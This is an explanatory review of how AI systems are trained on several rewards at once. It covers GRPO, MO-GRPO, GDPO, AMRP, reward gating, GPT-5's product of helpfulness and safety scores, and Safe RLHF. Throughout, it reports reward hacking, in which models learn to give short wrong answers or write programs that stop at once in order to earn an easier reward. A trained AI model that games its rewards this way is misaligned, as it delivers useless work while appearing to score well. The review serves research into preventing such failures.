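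Smith and colleagues admit that having more objectives may make a system harder to predict, and that strong conflicts between objectives might give it an incentive to modify or remove some of them. A commenter on their essay doubts that the approach is different, because any fixed formula for combining the scores is a single, more complicated objective. The commenter thinks the real advantages are that people can inspect the separate scores and can change the formula while the system is running. Inspecting the scores won't reveal a decline in something that has no score. Being able to change the formula is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of updating the reward, and it may be the best safety argument for keeping objectives separate.

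### Language models asked to keep a balance

Targets and diminishing returns also have to influence what a system actually does. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this with two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simulations described entirely in text. At each of 100 steps, the model saw the current quantities and its latest rewards, and replied with how much to harvest or consume. There were ten trials for each model and task:

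- Sustainability: harvest potatoes without depleting a stock that regrows more slowly when less of it is left.
- One target: keep a single quantity near its target despite random changes.
- Two targets: do the same for two independent quantities.
- Diminishing returns: divide up to ten units per step between two goals, each of which yields less reward the more of it the model has collected.

Both models mostly succeeded with one target. In the sustainability task, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest too much, and GPT-4o mini fell into needless cycles. The most striking failures occurred when the models had two quantities to manage. The table shows four of the runs that Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose as illustrations.

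| Task | Model | Position after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | A is 5 above its target of 100, B is 227 above |
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | A is 3 above its target of 100, B is 10,978 above |
| Diminishing returns | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Total of 1,076 for A and 154 for B |
| Diminishing returns, with a hint to balance | GPT-4o mini | Total of 125 for A and 1,105 for B |

In the first run, the model kept both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then began to overshoot on B. According to Pihlakas and colleagues, models that failed this way usually did not recover, though others succeeded until the end. The hint that balancing the two goals was beneficial improved the results considerably but did not prevent every failure.

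It is hard to tell how common the failures were. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no failure rates because they wanted to illustrate types of failure rather than rank models. Pihlakas and colleagues add that averages would hide the pattern, since failures begin at different steps and one run may favour A while another favours B. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, but they could still have counted the failures. They have released the raw logs, so others could do the count.

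The cause is also uncertain. One of Pihlakas and Kuriakose's hypotheses is that developers train models on weighted sums of rewards, which often favour putting everything into one objective. Another is that a model copies the pattern of its own recent answers. The second run in the table fits the copying hypothesis well. From step 31 the model consumed 15, 20, 25 and 30 units of B, and it kept adding five at a time, with a few interruptions, until it reached 325. A model maximising B would have had no reason to increase so slowly, because the supply was unlimited.

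These experiments show that telling a model about a target may not be enough to make it stop there. They do not test omitted objectives, since the models received a separate reward for each quantity. They also do not test training on targets, because the rewards were only text in the conversation, alongside an instruction to "optimise for the best rewards".

Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than 2026 models, and no other team seems to have published a replication. The closest independent evidence that Pihlakas and colleagues cite is Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which language models ran a simulated vending machine business. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, and again the models rarely recovered. But the causes included forgotten orders and misread delivery schedules, so the test is better evidence that models can lose track of long tasks than that they drift towards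 maximising one objective.

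## A language model rewarded for correct and short answers

The language models in the balancing experiments were told about their rewards but not trained on them. When developers do train a model on several rewards, it can learn to earn one and not another, even if the rewards cover everything the developers want. Suppose a developer wants correct answers to mathematics questions and would like them to be short. One program gives an answer 1 point if it is correct, another gives it 1 point if it has fewer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), and the developer adds up the points. In several recent experiments of this kind, the models learned to give short, wrong answers.

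### How GRPO turns scores into training

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each question. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same question. A training step works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, for example four.
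2. The reward programs score each answer, and the developer's rule adds up the scores.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals are spread. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. A larger advantage has a stronger effect.

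| Answer | Correct | Short | Total | Advantage | Advantage if "short" earns 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.09 |
| Correct but long | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −1.09 |

If correctness and shortness each earn one point, GRPO treats the correct long answer and the wrong short one alike. If shortness earns 10 points instead, training makes the correct long answer less likely and the wrong short one more likely.

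### A guess or a solution

Li and colleagues analyse a simple model of this situation. The language model has three possible actions, but one is useless and training soon eliminates it. Of the other two, the brevity action is a quick guess, which is always short and is correct with a probability called the compatibility of the two rewards. The correctness action is a worked solution, which is both correct and short with the same probability. Otherwise it is long, and the probability that a long solution is correct is called the primary success rate.

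If the compatibility is 0.1 and the primary success rate is 0.9, the worked solution is correct with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91.

| | Brevity action | Correctness action |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being correct | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Chance of being short | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Score with equal weights of one | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Score with 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity | 0.19 | 0.829 |

Both actions are Pareto efficient, because each does better on one objective. A model can therefore always guess and still be efficient. If it maximizes the sum with equal weights, it must guess. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it must give the worked solution instead.

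Li and colleagues' first theorem covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike, never lowers the total when an answer earns another reward, and gives more for one reward than for none. Under any such rule, if the compatibility and the primary success rate are both below 1, GRPO's average updates always lead to the brevity action, even if the model starts out strongly favouring worked solutions. Both actions are equally likely to produce an answer that is correct and short. In the remaining 90% of cases in this example, a guess always earns one reward, while a worked solution earns one only 90% of the time. The guess therefore earns 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 more on average, which is the difference between 1.10 and 1.01.

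If a trained model keeps guessing, there are three possible faults:

- The weights may be wrong, like the equal weights here for a developer who cares mainly about correctness.
- The weights may be right, but training may fail to maximise the sum. A model that guesses despite weights of 0.9 and 0.1 has this fault.
- No weighted sum may express what the developer wants. Suppose a short wrong answer is worthless, but a short correct answer is better than a long correct one. To make the short wrong answer worthless, the developer has to set the weight on brevity to zero, and then brevity doesn't count for correct answers either.

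The patient who needed a medical answer to be both correct and readable had a similar problem with adding.

### Wrong weights, often by accident

A developer can choose the wrong weights without realising it, because a reward's spread also acts as a weight. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that in GRPO, if the rewards are uncorrelated and the groups are very large, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the total reward's. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has very little effect on training.

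Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. Both correlations are then 0.71. In the table of four answers, the advantages become 2, 0, 0 and −2, whether a short answer earns 1 point or 10. MO-GRPO applies the same variance normalisation that could give the ten parties nearly equal shares, but does so separately for each group of answers.

Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more, and GRPO raised them at the expense of accuracy. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model began to return simple English sentences instead of Japanese ones, because the readability score did not penalise them. GPT-4o mini, the judge, preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared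 with 68.8% when the model was trained with MO-GRPO.

Two further tests suggest that the fault was in the scores rather than in adding them. In the first, Ichihara and colleagues rescaled each reward by a mean and spread calculated in advance, which amounts to choosing better fixed weights. This also prevented the problem, although MO-GRPO did slightly better. They note that a fixed scale needs extra preparation and may suit some kinds of text better than others.

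In the second test, translation into Chinese, the researchers fixed the readability score itself. Under the original score, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese. Adding a large penalty for such outputs reduced this to 1.2%. The judge then preferred the model's translations to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, close to the 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

Normalisation can also preserve the balance between two rewards by keeping both scores from changing much. In a test on following instructions, one reward tended to favour long answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the Llama model's score on the first reward from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its score on the second from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right result when both rewards matter, but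 warn that equal weights after normalisation may be wrong if one objective is more important than another.

Li and colleagues tested equal weights on rewards that already had the same scale. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for an answer under 200 tokens. Its answers shrank to guesses of about nine tokens. On new problems, 21% of its answers were correct and all were short, for an average total of 1.21. The best alternative in the study, a model that earned credit for brevity only on correct answers, was correct 44% of the time and short 71% of the time. Its average total was 1.14, so the guessing model was better by this measure.

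### A sound objective, badly optimised

In other experiments, training failed to find policies that would have scored higher on the reward it was supposed to maximise. In a simple test by Ichihara and colleagues, a program repeatedly chose one of 50 options and received three rewards. The same option had the highest average for all three, so there was nothing to trade off. But the random noise in the first reward had a standard deviation of 10, compared with 1 and 0.1 in the others. GRPO learned slowly or settled on a worse option because this noise outweighed the more reliable rewards, whereas MO-GRPO learned to raise all three.

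GRPO can also lose information when it adds rewards before normalising. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with groups of two answers and two all-or-nothing rewards. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the second answer earns both rewards, although it is then a better answer than one that earns a single reward.

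Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does. This gives the answer with both rewards an advantage of 1.41. GDPO then normalises the sums across all the questions in a training batch, so that the updates don't grow with the number of rewards.

Liu and colleagues also claim that normalising each reward separately helps when every answer in a group has the same total reward. In their example, the first two of three answers earn one reward and the third earns the other. The model learns nothing from this group under GRPO because every total is 1. But it also learns nothing under GDPO unless the two rewards have unequal weights, because with equal weights the normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel out.

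In their experiments, GDPO did better than GRPO in every setting. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools correctly and in the right format, and GDPO scored higher on both over five runs. A version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation matched GDPO on correctness but failed to learn the format. On mathematics, correctness began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO. Accuracy on problems from AIME, an American competition, was up to 6.3% higher with GDPO for one model and 2.3% higher for another. They also tested GDPO on programming with three rewards, for passing tests, keeping to a length limit and avoiding bugs.

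The fastest documented collapse appears in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3-4B. The study gave equal weights to rewards for accuracy, format and length. The length reward fell only for answers over 2,800 tokens and reached zero at 3,000, where the program cut answers off. Between training steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2.

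A correct answer with the right format and length earns 3 points, so solving the problem still gave the highest total reward. But a wrong answer that meets the other two requirements earns 2, and it was easier for the model to produce. Once most answers were of this kind, few groups contained a correct one for GRPO to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues call this shortcut lock-in. Simulated humanoid robots settled into a similar local optimum, in which they fell frequently.

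### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. It multiplies three factors for each reward:

- Shortfall is larger when the reward's average is below the average of all the rewards.
- Volatility is larger when the reward varies a lot relative to its average.
- Progress is larger when the reward is standing still or falling.

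AMRP then scales the products so that the weights average 1. Suppose the rewards are all-or-nothing, accuracy averages 0.3, format and length average 0.9 each, and none of these averages is changing. With the paper's settings for mathematics, the weights are about 2.60 for accuracy and 0.20 each for format and length. A wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements then earns 0.40, while a correct answer that fails both earns 2.60.

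The table shows the Qwen3-4B model's average scores on three sets of mathematics problems. Dynamic reward balancing is an earlier method. The version used here gives more weight to rewards that have recently improved.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| GRPO, accuracy fixed at twice the weight of each other reward | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 | 80.05 |
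| GRPO, dynamic reward balancing | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| GDPO, equal fixed weights | 52.54 | 86.20 | 85.83 | 74.86 |
| GRPO with AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with equal fixed weights left the model less accurate than before, partly because of poor optimisation. Dynamic reward balancing and doubling the weight on accuracy each gave better scores for accuracy, format and length than equal weights did, so the model trained with equal weights was not Pareto efficient among the models in the table.

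AMRP raised accuracy from 37.53 to 60.72 but lowered the average of the three criteria from 75.35 to 66.75. A developer should therefore prefer it to equal fixed weights only if accuracy matters more than about 2.1 times as much as each of format and length, and to dynamic reward balancing only if it matters more than about 5.4 times as much. Many developers would accept even the higher ratio, since a short, well-formatted wrong answer has little use. But that would mean equal weights were wrong from the start, and AMRP would be correcting the objective as well as the training.

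AMRP has no information about which reward matters most. It raised the weight on accuracy because accuracy lagged, and it would do the same for format if the model gave accurate answers in the wrong format. A developer can add a fixed preference for some rewards, but in this test a preference for accuracy left average accuracy about the same, at 60.19.

The gain also depends on the settings. With other settings, AMRP's accuracy ranged from 54.45 to 60.72, and the lowest was slightly below the untrained model's. Yuan and colleagues mostly report single runs, so chance may explain some of these differences.

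Models rewarded for correct answers and for citing their sources had a similar problem. In one case the retrieved documents contained the answer, a minister called Rob Davies. The model cited the right document and described his department fluently but never named him. AMRP raised the average of correctness and citation quality from 51.03 to 59.13 for Qwen3-4B and from 59.21 to 75.56 for a Llama model. It gained less than one point when the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together.

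### Whether a lower weight is enough

Li and colleagues report that the simplest remedy, a lower fixed weight on brevity, delays the collapse but does not reliably prevent it. Qwen3-4B still collapsed to nine-token answers when they trained it with weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity. On new problems, 20% of its answers were correct and all were short, for an average reward of 0.28. When the same model was trained on correctness alone, its answers were 50% correct and 20% short, which earns 0.47 under the same weights, so the weighted training missed a policy that scores much higher on the reward it was optimizing.

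The cause is the division by the standard deviation. Suppose all four answers to a hard question are wrong and only one is short. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the total rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. The short answer's advantage is 1.73, the same as it would be with a weight of 1 or 0.001. The low weight matters only when the group contains a correct answer. The untrained Qwen3-4B got about 5% of its attempts right on these problems. If all the problems were equally hard for it, about two thirds of groups of eight would contain no correct answer.

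Li and colleagues calculated how low the weight on brevity, relative to correctness, must be in their simple model when no answer can be both correct and short. If worked solutions succeed 30% of the time, exact maximisation of the sum favours them when the relative weight is below 0.3. With GRPO, it must be below about 0.21, even if the language model starts out mostly writing worked solutions. If the language model starts out mostly guessing, it keeps guessing even at a relative weight of 0.001, the lowest they tried.

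Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, restores the threshold of 0.3 in these calculations. But Li and colleagues used only equal weights when they trained language models with Dr. GRPO, so they did not test whether a low weight would have prevented the collapse.

Their evidence that a lower weight only delays the collapse comes from trials with just one model, Qwen3-1.7B, and a different second reward. That reward imitated a faulty grader by giving a point to any negative answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. At every weight tested from 0.1 to 0.5, nearly all of the model's answers ended up negative. With the larger Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 on the same reward did little harm. Its pass@4, the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts, was 0.616, compared with 0.634 for training on correctness alone. A low weight can therefore work,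 but a developer can't count on it for another model or reward.

Other results from the same study also point to poor optimisation. In one test, an answer earned a reward only if it was both correct and short. Qwen3-4B again collapsed to guesses, and 20.5% of its answers met both conditions, compared with 33.2% under a reward that also gave some credit for long correct answers. In another test, the weight on brevity fell to zero once at least half the answers were short. Training then continued on correctness alone, but the model never recovered.

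Chance can also affect the result. Li and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model under each of two rules that give every answer the same advantage. Under one rule, the model reasoned briefly and was correct at least 55% of the time, while under the other it guessed without reasoning and was correct less than 30% of the time.

### Conflicting results on normalisation

According to Ichihara et al. and Liu et al., normalising each reward separately prevents any one reward from dominating. But Li et al. found that MO-GRPO collapsed, as the ordinary sum did. With the brevity reward, pass@4 on Qwen3-4B was 0.217 for MO-GRPO and 0.220 for the ordinary sum.

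These results are compatible. In the translation tests, the rewards had different spreads, so normalising them corrected an unintended weighting. In Li and colleagues' tests, correctness and brevity were each worth one point, so there was no difference in units to correct.

Separate normalisation can even make matters worse, because it gives more credit for whichever success is rarer in the group. Suppose two of four answers are correct and long, one is wrong and short, and one is wrong and long. Ordinary GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.58. MO-GRPO gives 0.42 to each correct answer and 0.73 to the short wrong one.

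The effect depends on how often an answer can be both correct and short. In the simple model with a compatibility of 0.1, MO-GRPO moved to the brevity action sooner than GRPO. With a compatibility of 0.2 and the same starting point, MO-GRPO stayed with worked solutions, while GRPO still ended up guessing. Li and colleagues' theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, and these calculations show why it could not simply be extended to do so.

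Li and colleagues did not test GDPO. In Yuan and colleagues' study, it raised accuracy with equal weights from 37.53 to 52.54, still below the untrained model's 55.92. Their result was probably better partly because their length reward allowed enough length for a full solution. Li and colleagues set a much tighter target and cut answers off at 512 tokens, so correct answers were rare from the start. When they allowed a 30-billion-parameter model 4,096 tokens and rewarded answers under 512, adding the rewards lowered accuracy only from 0.708 to 0.579. But even with a longer limit, the reward for negative answers reduced accuracy to 0.044.

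### Credit for brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues warn that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, a model may pursue the easier one whatever the weights are. They recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold, and report that this works better than raising the harder reward's weight. Li and colleagues call their version of this idea trust-anchored gating. In the setting they used, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer earns 0.5 and a correct short answer earns 1.

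No weighted sum of correctness and brevity gives these scores, but the developer can still produce them with a sum by giving half a point for a correct answer and another half for an answer that is both correct and short. In the simple model, the brevity action now earns 0.10 and the correctness action 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average updates then lead to the correctness action from any starting point, as long as worked solutions sometimes succeed and the compatibility is below 1. When every answer in a group is wrong, they all score 0, so the group no longer trains the model to be brief.

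| Qwen3-4B trained on | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum of correctness and brevity | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Gated reward | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

Gating also worked for programming tasks. When Li and colleagues added a reward for programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, Qwen3-4B learned to write programs that stopped immediately. Its pass@4 fell to 0.108 with the summed rewards. With gating, it was 0.585, close to the 0.593 from training on correctness alone.

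Even with gating, a model can score higher by giving up some correctness for brevity. It averages 0.5 if its answers are all correct but long, and 0.6 if they are all short but only 60% are correct. This trade-off does not appear in the theorem because both actions in the simple model are equally likely to be correct and short at once. A developer who wants to give up less accuracy for brevity can raise the score for a correct long answer from 0.5 to, say, 0.8.

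The gated model also gave more short wrong answers than the model trained only on correctness, 37% compared with 8%. Short wrong answers earned no reward, so the model probably learned to answer briefly on problems it could solve and then did the same on problems it could not. 44% of the gated model's answers were correct, compared with 50% for the model trained only on correctness.

The developer must also decide which reward controls the others. Li and colleagues propose training the model briefly on each reward alone and choosing the reward that changes its behaviour least, since shortcuts tend to produce answers that the original model would almost never give. This method picked correctness in every setting they tested. They acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward reflects what the developer wants. A developer who already knows that correctness matters most doesn't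 need this test, and gating doesn't help when two rewards deserve equal priority.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

A developer can also train a separate model on each reward and combine the models afterwards. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues to do this by interpolating between the models. This prevents an easy reward from crowding out a harder one during training and lets the developer change the mixture later without retraining.

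The simplest mixture picks one of the models at random for each question. In the two-action example, an even mixture of guesses and worked solutions is correct 50.5% of the time and short 55% of the time. But its answers are both correct and short only 10% of the time, the same rate as either model alone. The user gets a guess for half of the questions, much as Alice or Bob went hungry when the robot tossed a coin for a single meal.

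Interpolating between the models' parameters produces a single new model, which might write the short solutions that neither original model writes. Nothing guarantees this, especially if the model trained on brevity guesses in nine tokens and the other model uses hundreds of tokens to reason. Li and colleagues did not include such a mixture in their comparison. The developer would still have to choose the proportions, and a mixture that is correct half the time may be worse than a model whose only fault is long answers.

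## A language model rewarded for helpfulness and safety

A short wrong answer is of little use to anyone, so a developer can choose not to reward its brevity without any downside. But a dangerous answer may be exactly what the user asked for, so the developer has to decide whether high helpfulness can make up for low safety.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for something that could help them hurt people. Response A gives full instructions, B is vaguer but still reveals a little too much, and C is only a refusal. Each gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for safety.

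| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B: vaguer answer | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| C: bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

All three responses are Pareto efficient. B gets a higher weighted sum than A only if safety weighs more than 1.2 times as much as helpfulness. But C beats B whenever safety weighs more than 0.7 times as much, so no weights make B the best of the three. Like the policy that gave Alice and Bob four points each, B lies in a dent in the Pareto front. A chatbot that maximises a weighted sum will either comply fully or refuse flatly, while one that maximises the product will choose B.

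With the product, greater helpfulness can still make up for lower safety. It ranks B above C, although C breaks no rule, and a response with a safety score of 0.5 ties with a fully safe one if it is twice as helpful. Helpfulness can't offset a safety score of exactly zero, but this protection depends on a judge who is willing to give zeros. If A got 0.25 for safety, the product would rank it above B.

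### Safe-completions in GPT-5

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies scores for helpfulness and safety. Its earlier models, such as o3, learned to decide from the user's request whether to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show why this is brittle. They asked o3 twice for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when the wording was slightly more suspicious. Given the engineering version, GPT-5 withheld the details but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

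Safe-completion training judges the response instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then works as follows:

1. The model responds to a safety-related prompt.
2. One reward model scores the response's safety from 0 to 1 against OpenAI's content policy. Full compliance earns 1, a severe or definite violation earns 0, and borderline cases fall in between.
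3. Another reward model scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering something safe and useful.
4. The final reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score.

The product resembles the gated reward for short answers, which gave credit for brevity only when the answer was correct, except that the product can give partial credit. Because it applies to each response and not to average scores, it can also violate ex ante Pareto. That is hardly an objection when a response needs to be both helpful and safe.

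Giving credit for indirect help matters as much as multiplying the scores. If only direct help counted, the model would earn close to zero whether it explained how to build a weapon or refused, so training would give it little reason to refuse. With credit for indirect help, a refusal that offers good alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, earning a reward of 0.6.

A weakness remains, because a dangerous response earns no less than a useless one. Suppose the safety judge has a 70% chance of giving a full answer a score of 1 and a 30% chance of giving it 0. If the answer is perfectly helpful, its expected reward is 0.7. A fully safe alternative with a helpfulness of 0.5 earns only 0.5, so the model does better by taking the risk. If a severe violation earned a reward of −1 instead of 0, the full answer's expected reward would fall to 0.4, below that of the safe alternative.

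The paper describes GPT-5 as of August 2025, and OpenAI may have used other rules since. Yuan and colleagues also report that, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic preferred responses that both followed its policy and were more helpful, but did not explicitly optimise a combined score. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader shift in research from bare refusals towards safe but informative responses. Its own method does not change which requests the model refuses, but is designed to make the refusals more constructive.

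### Safer on average, with milder failures

OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. The first pair was a controlled comparison between two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, was more realistic, but these models also differ in design, data and general ability. Each model gave four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and another model graded the responses.

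In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same when intent was clearly benign or malicious. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Safety dropped slightly only on malicious prompts about illegal activity, and the researchers think the additional failures there were probably mild. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points when intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious.

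Human reviewers also compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They did not see OpenAI's policy, so their ratings are a useful check on graders that apply it.

| Model | Rated safe or borderline safe | Judged more helpful than the other model in its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
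| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Reviewers still rated one in ten of GPT-5 Thinking's responses unsafe to some degree, but its failures were milder than o3's. The share rated clearly unsafe was half of o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. One would expect this from a reward that falls with the severity of a violation, since the model loses less reward for a minor violation than for a serious one.

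The experiments support safe-completion training as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores. The training also changed the examples, judged responses instead of requests and gave credit for indirect help, and OpenAI does not report a version that added the same two scores.

Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, scored responses on twelve principles, such as factuality and toxicity, and compared a weighted sum, a geometric mean, the minimum and several other rules for combining the scores. When he trained GPT-2-medium, a small and now very old model, with each rule, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences between the resulting versions were indistinguishable from noise. But this test measured which responses the judge preferred on average, so a rule that prevented a few severe failures would have scored only slightly higher. The choice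 of rule also matters less when the objectives seldom conflict.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Another approach is to treat safety as a limit instead of a score to trade against helpfulness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The annotators also ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The researchers used these labels to train one model to assign a reward for helpfulness and another to assign a cost, positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. They then trained the chatbot to maximize its reward while keeping its average cost within a limit.

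*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the quantity to maximise as the average of

*r* − *λ*(*c* − *d*),

where *r* is the reward, *c* the cost, *d* the limit and *λ* the penalty. At any given moment this is a weighted sum, but the penalty changes during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also handle images, gives the update rule. The penalty rises when the average cost is above the limit, falls when it is below, and changes faster the larger the gap.

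Suppose the limit is 0, a dangerous answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a safe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The dangerous answer scores higher as long as the penalty is below two thirds. If the chatbot keeps giving dangerous answers and its average cost stays above the limit, the penalty rises past two thirds and the safe answer scores higher. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess the right weight in advance. Dai and colleagues report that three rounds of training with this method made Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, both more helpful and more harmless, and balanced the two better than fixed weights did.

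The limit applies only to the average cost. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be safe, but considered this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem safety compensation, in which an extremely cautious answer about one topic offsets a dangerous answer about another. If one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 although the second response is unsafe.

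Peng and colleagues showed this with a model that already met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. Their remedy counts every negative cost as zero, so the costs in the example become 0 and 5, and caution on one prompt can't offset a violation on another. Training with this rule reduced the number of unsafe responses. But with any finite penalty, a large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh a violation within a single response.

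The original method also does not guarantee that the finished model will meet even the average limit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists stricter successors. One requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than its average.

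### Thresholds and strict priority

A safety threshold prevents a response's helpfulness from making up for a low safety score. The system considers only responses whose safety score reaches a set level, then picks the most helpful of them. With a threshold of 0.5, it picks B from the first table, and with a threshold of 0.6, it picks C. A doesn't qualify at either threshold, however helpful it is. The drawbacks are that the result depends heavily on one number and that safety above the threshold doesn't affect the choice.

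An agent with a threshold may also stop doing anything useful. Peter Vamplew and others saw this in simulated agents that had to keep their side effects below a set level. The agents often balanced their task and their side effects well, but during training they sometimes stopped taking useful actions when the risk of crossing the threshold was too high. Similarly, a household robot with a 1% limit on the risk of an accident would stand still if carrying soup to the table had a 2% risk and standing still had none. A smooth penalty would let the robot weigh the benefit of serving the soup against the risk, but a big enough benefit could again outweigh an accident.

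Lexicographic priority is stricter still. Without a threshold, it always ranks the safer response higher, however small the difference in safety. A bare refusal with a safety score of 1 beats a perfectly helpful answer with a safety score of 0.99. Reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so helpfulness would almost never affect the ranking. The ideal chatbot under this rule would refuse any request that carried the slightest risk.

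In *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried lexicographic priority in a driving simulator. The safety reward gave the car points at each step for staying in the right-hand lane and near its centre, and deducted up to 0.7 points for driving below 20 km/h. The car lost 2,000 points if it crashed. The other reward was for speed and progress towards the destination. The lexicographic agent arrived without crashing in 98.7% of runs, but averaged only 20.8 km/h and used 998 of the 1,100 steps allowed.

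That speed is barely above the minimum, so the agent probably kept moving mainly because the safety reward penalised slow driving. Without that penalty, a car parked in the right-hand lane would have earned the full safety reward. Designers who give safety strict priority may therefore have to include some usefulness in the definition of safety.

The lexicographic method adjusts a weight on safety during training, and this weight settled at about 5.7. The researchers then trained a new agent on an ordinary weighted sum with that weight. It drove at 7.5 km/h and never crashed, but it never reached its destination. The researchers think it got stuck in a local optimum. The weight itself was probably not the cause, because the slow agent did worse even on safety as the designers had defined it. The reported averages suggest that it earned about 0.1 points of safety reward per step, compared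 with about 0.3 for the lexicographic agent. On a different track, an agent trained with the same weight reached its destination in 98% of runs at an average of 33 km/h, although it ignored the right-hand lane.

### A safety channel that can be outbid

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* that normalising each reward channel separately, as GDPO does, limits the influence of each channel, including safety. Their argument concerns a language model that talks to simulated dementia patients, as a practice partner for student caregivers. They compare their method, T²-GRPO, with a version of GDPO that has five channels, including one for safety.

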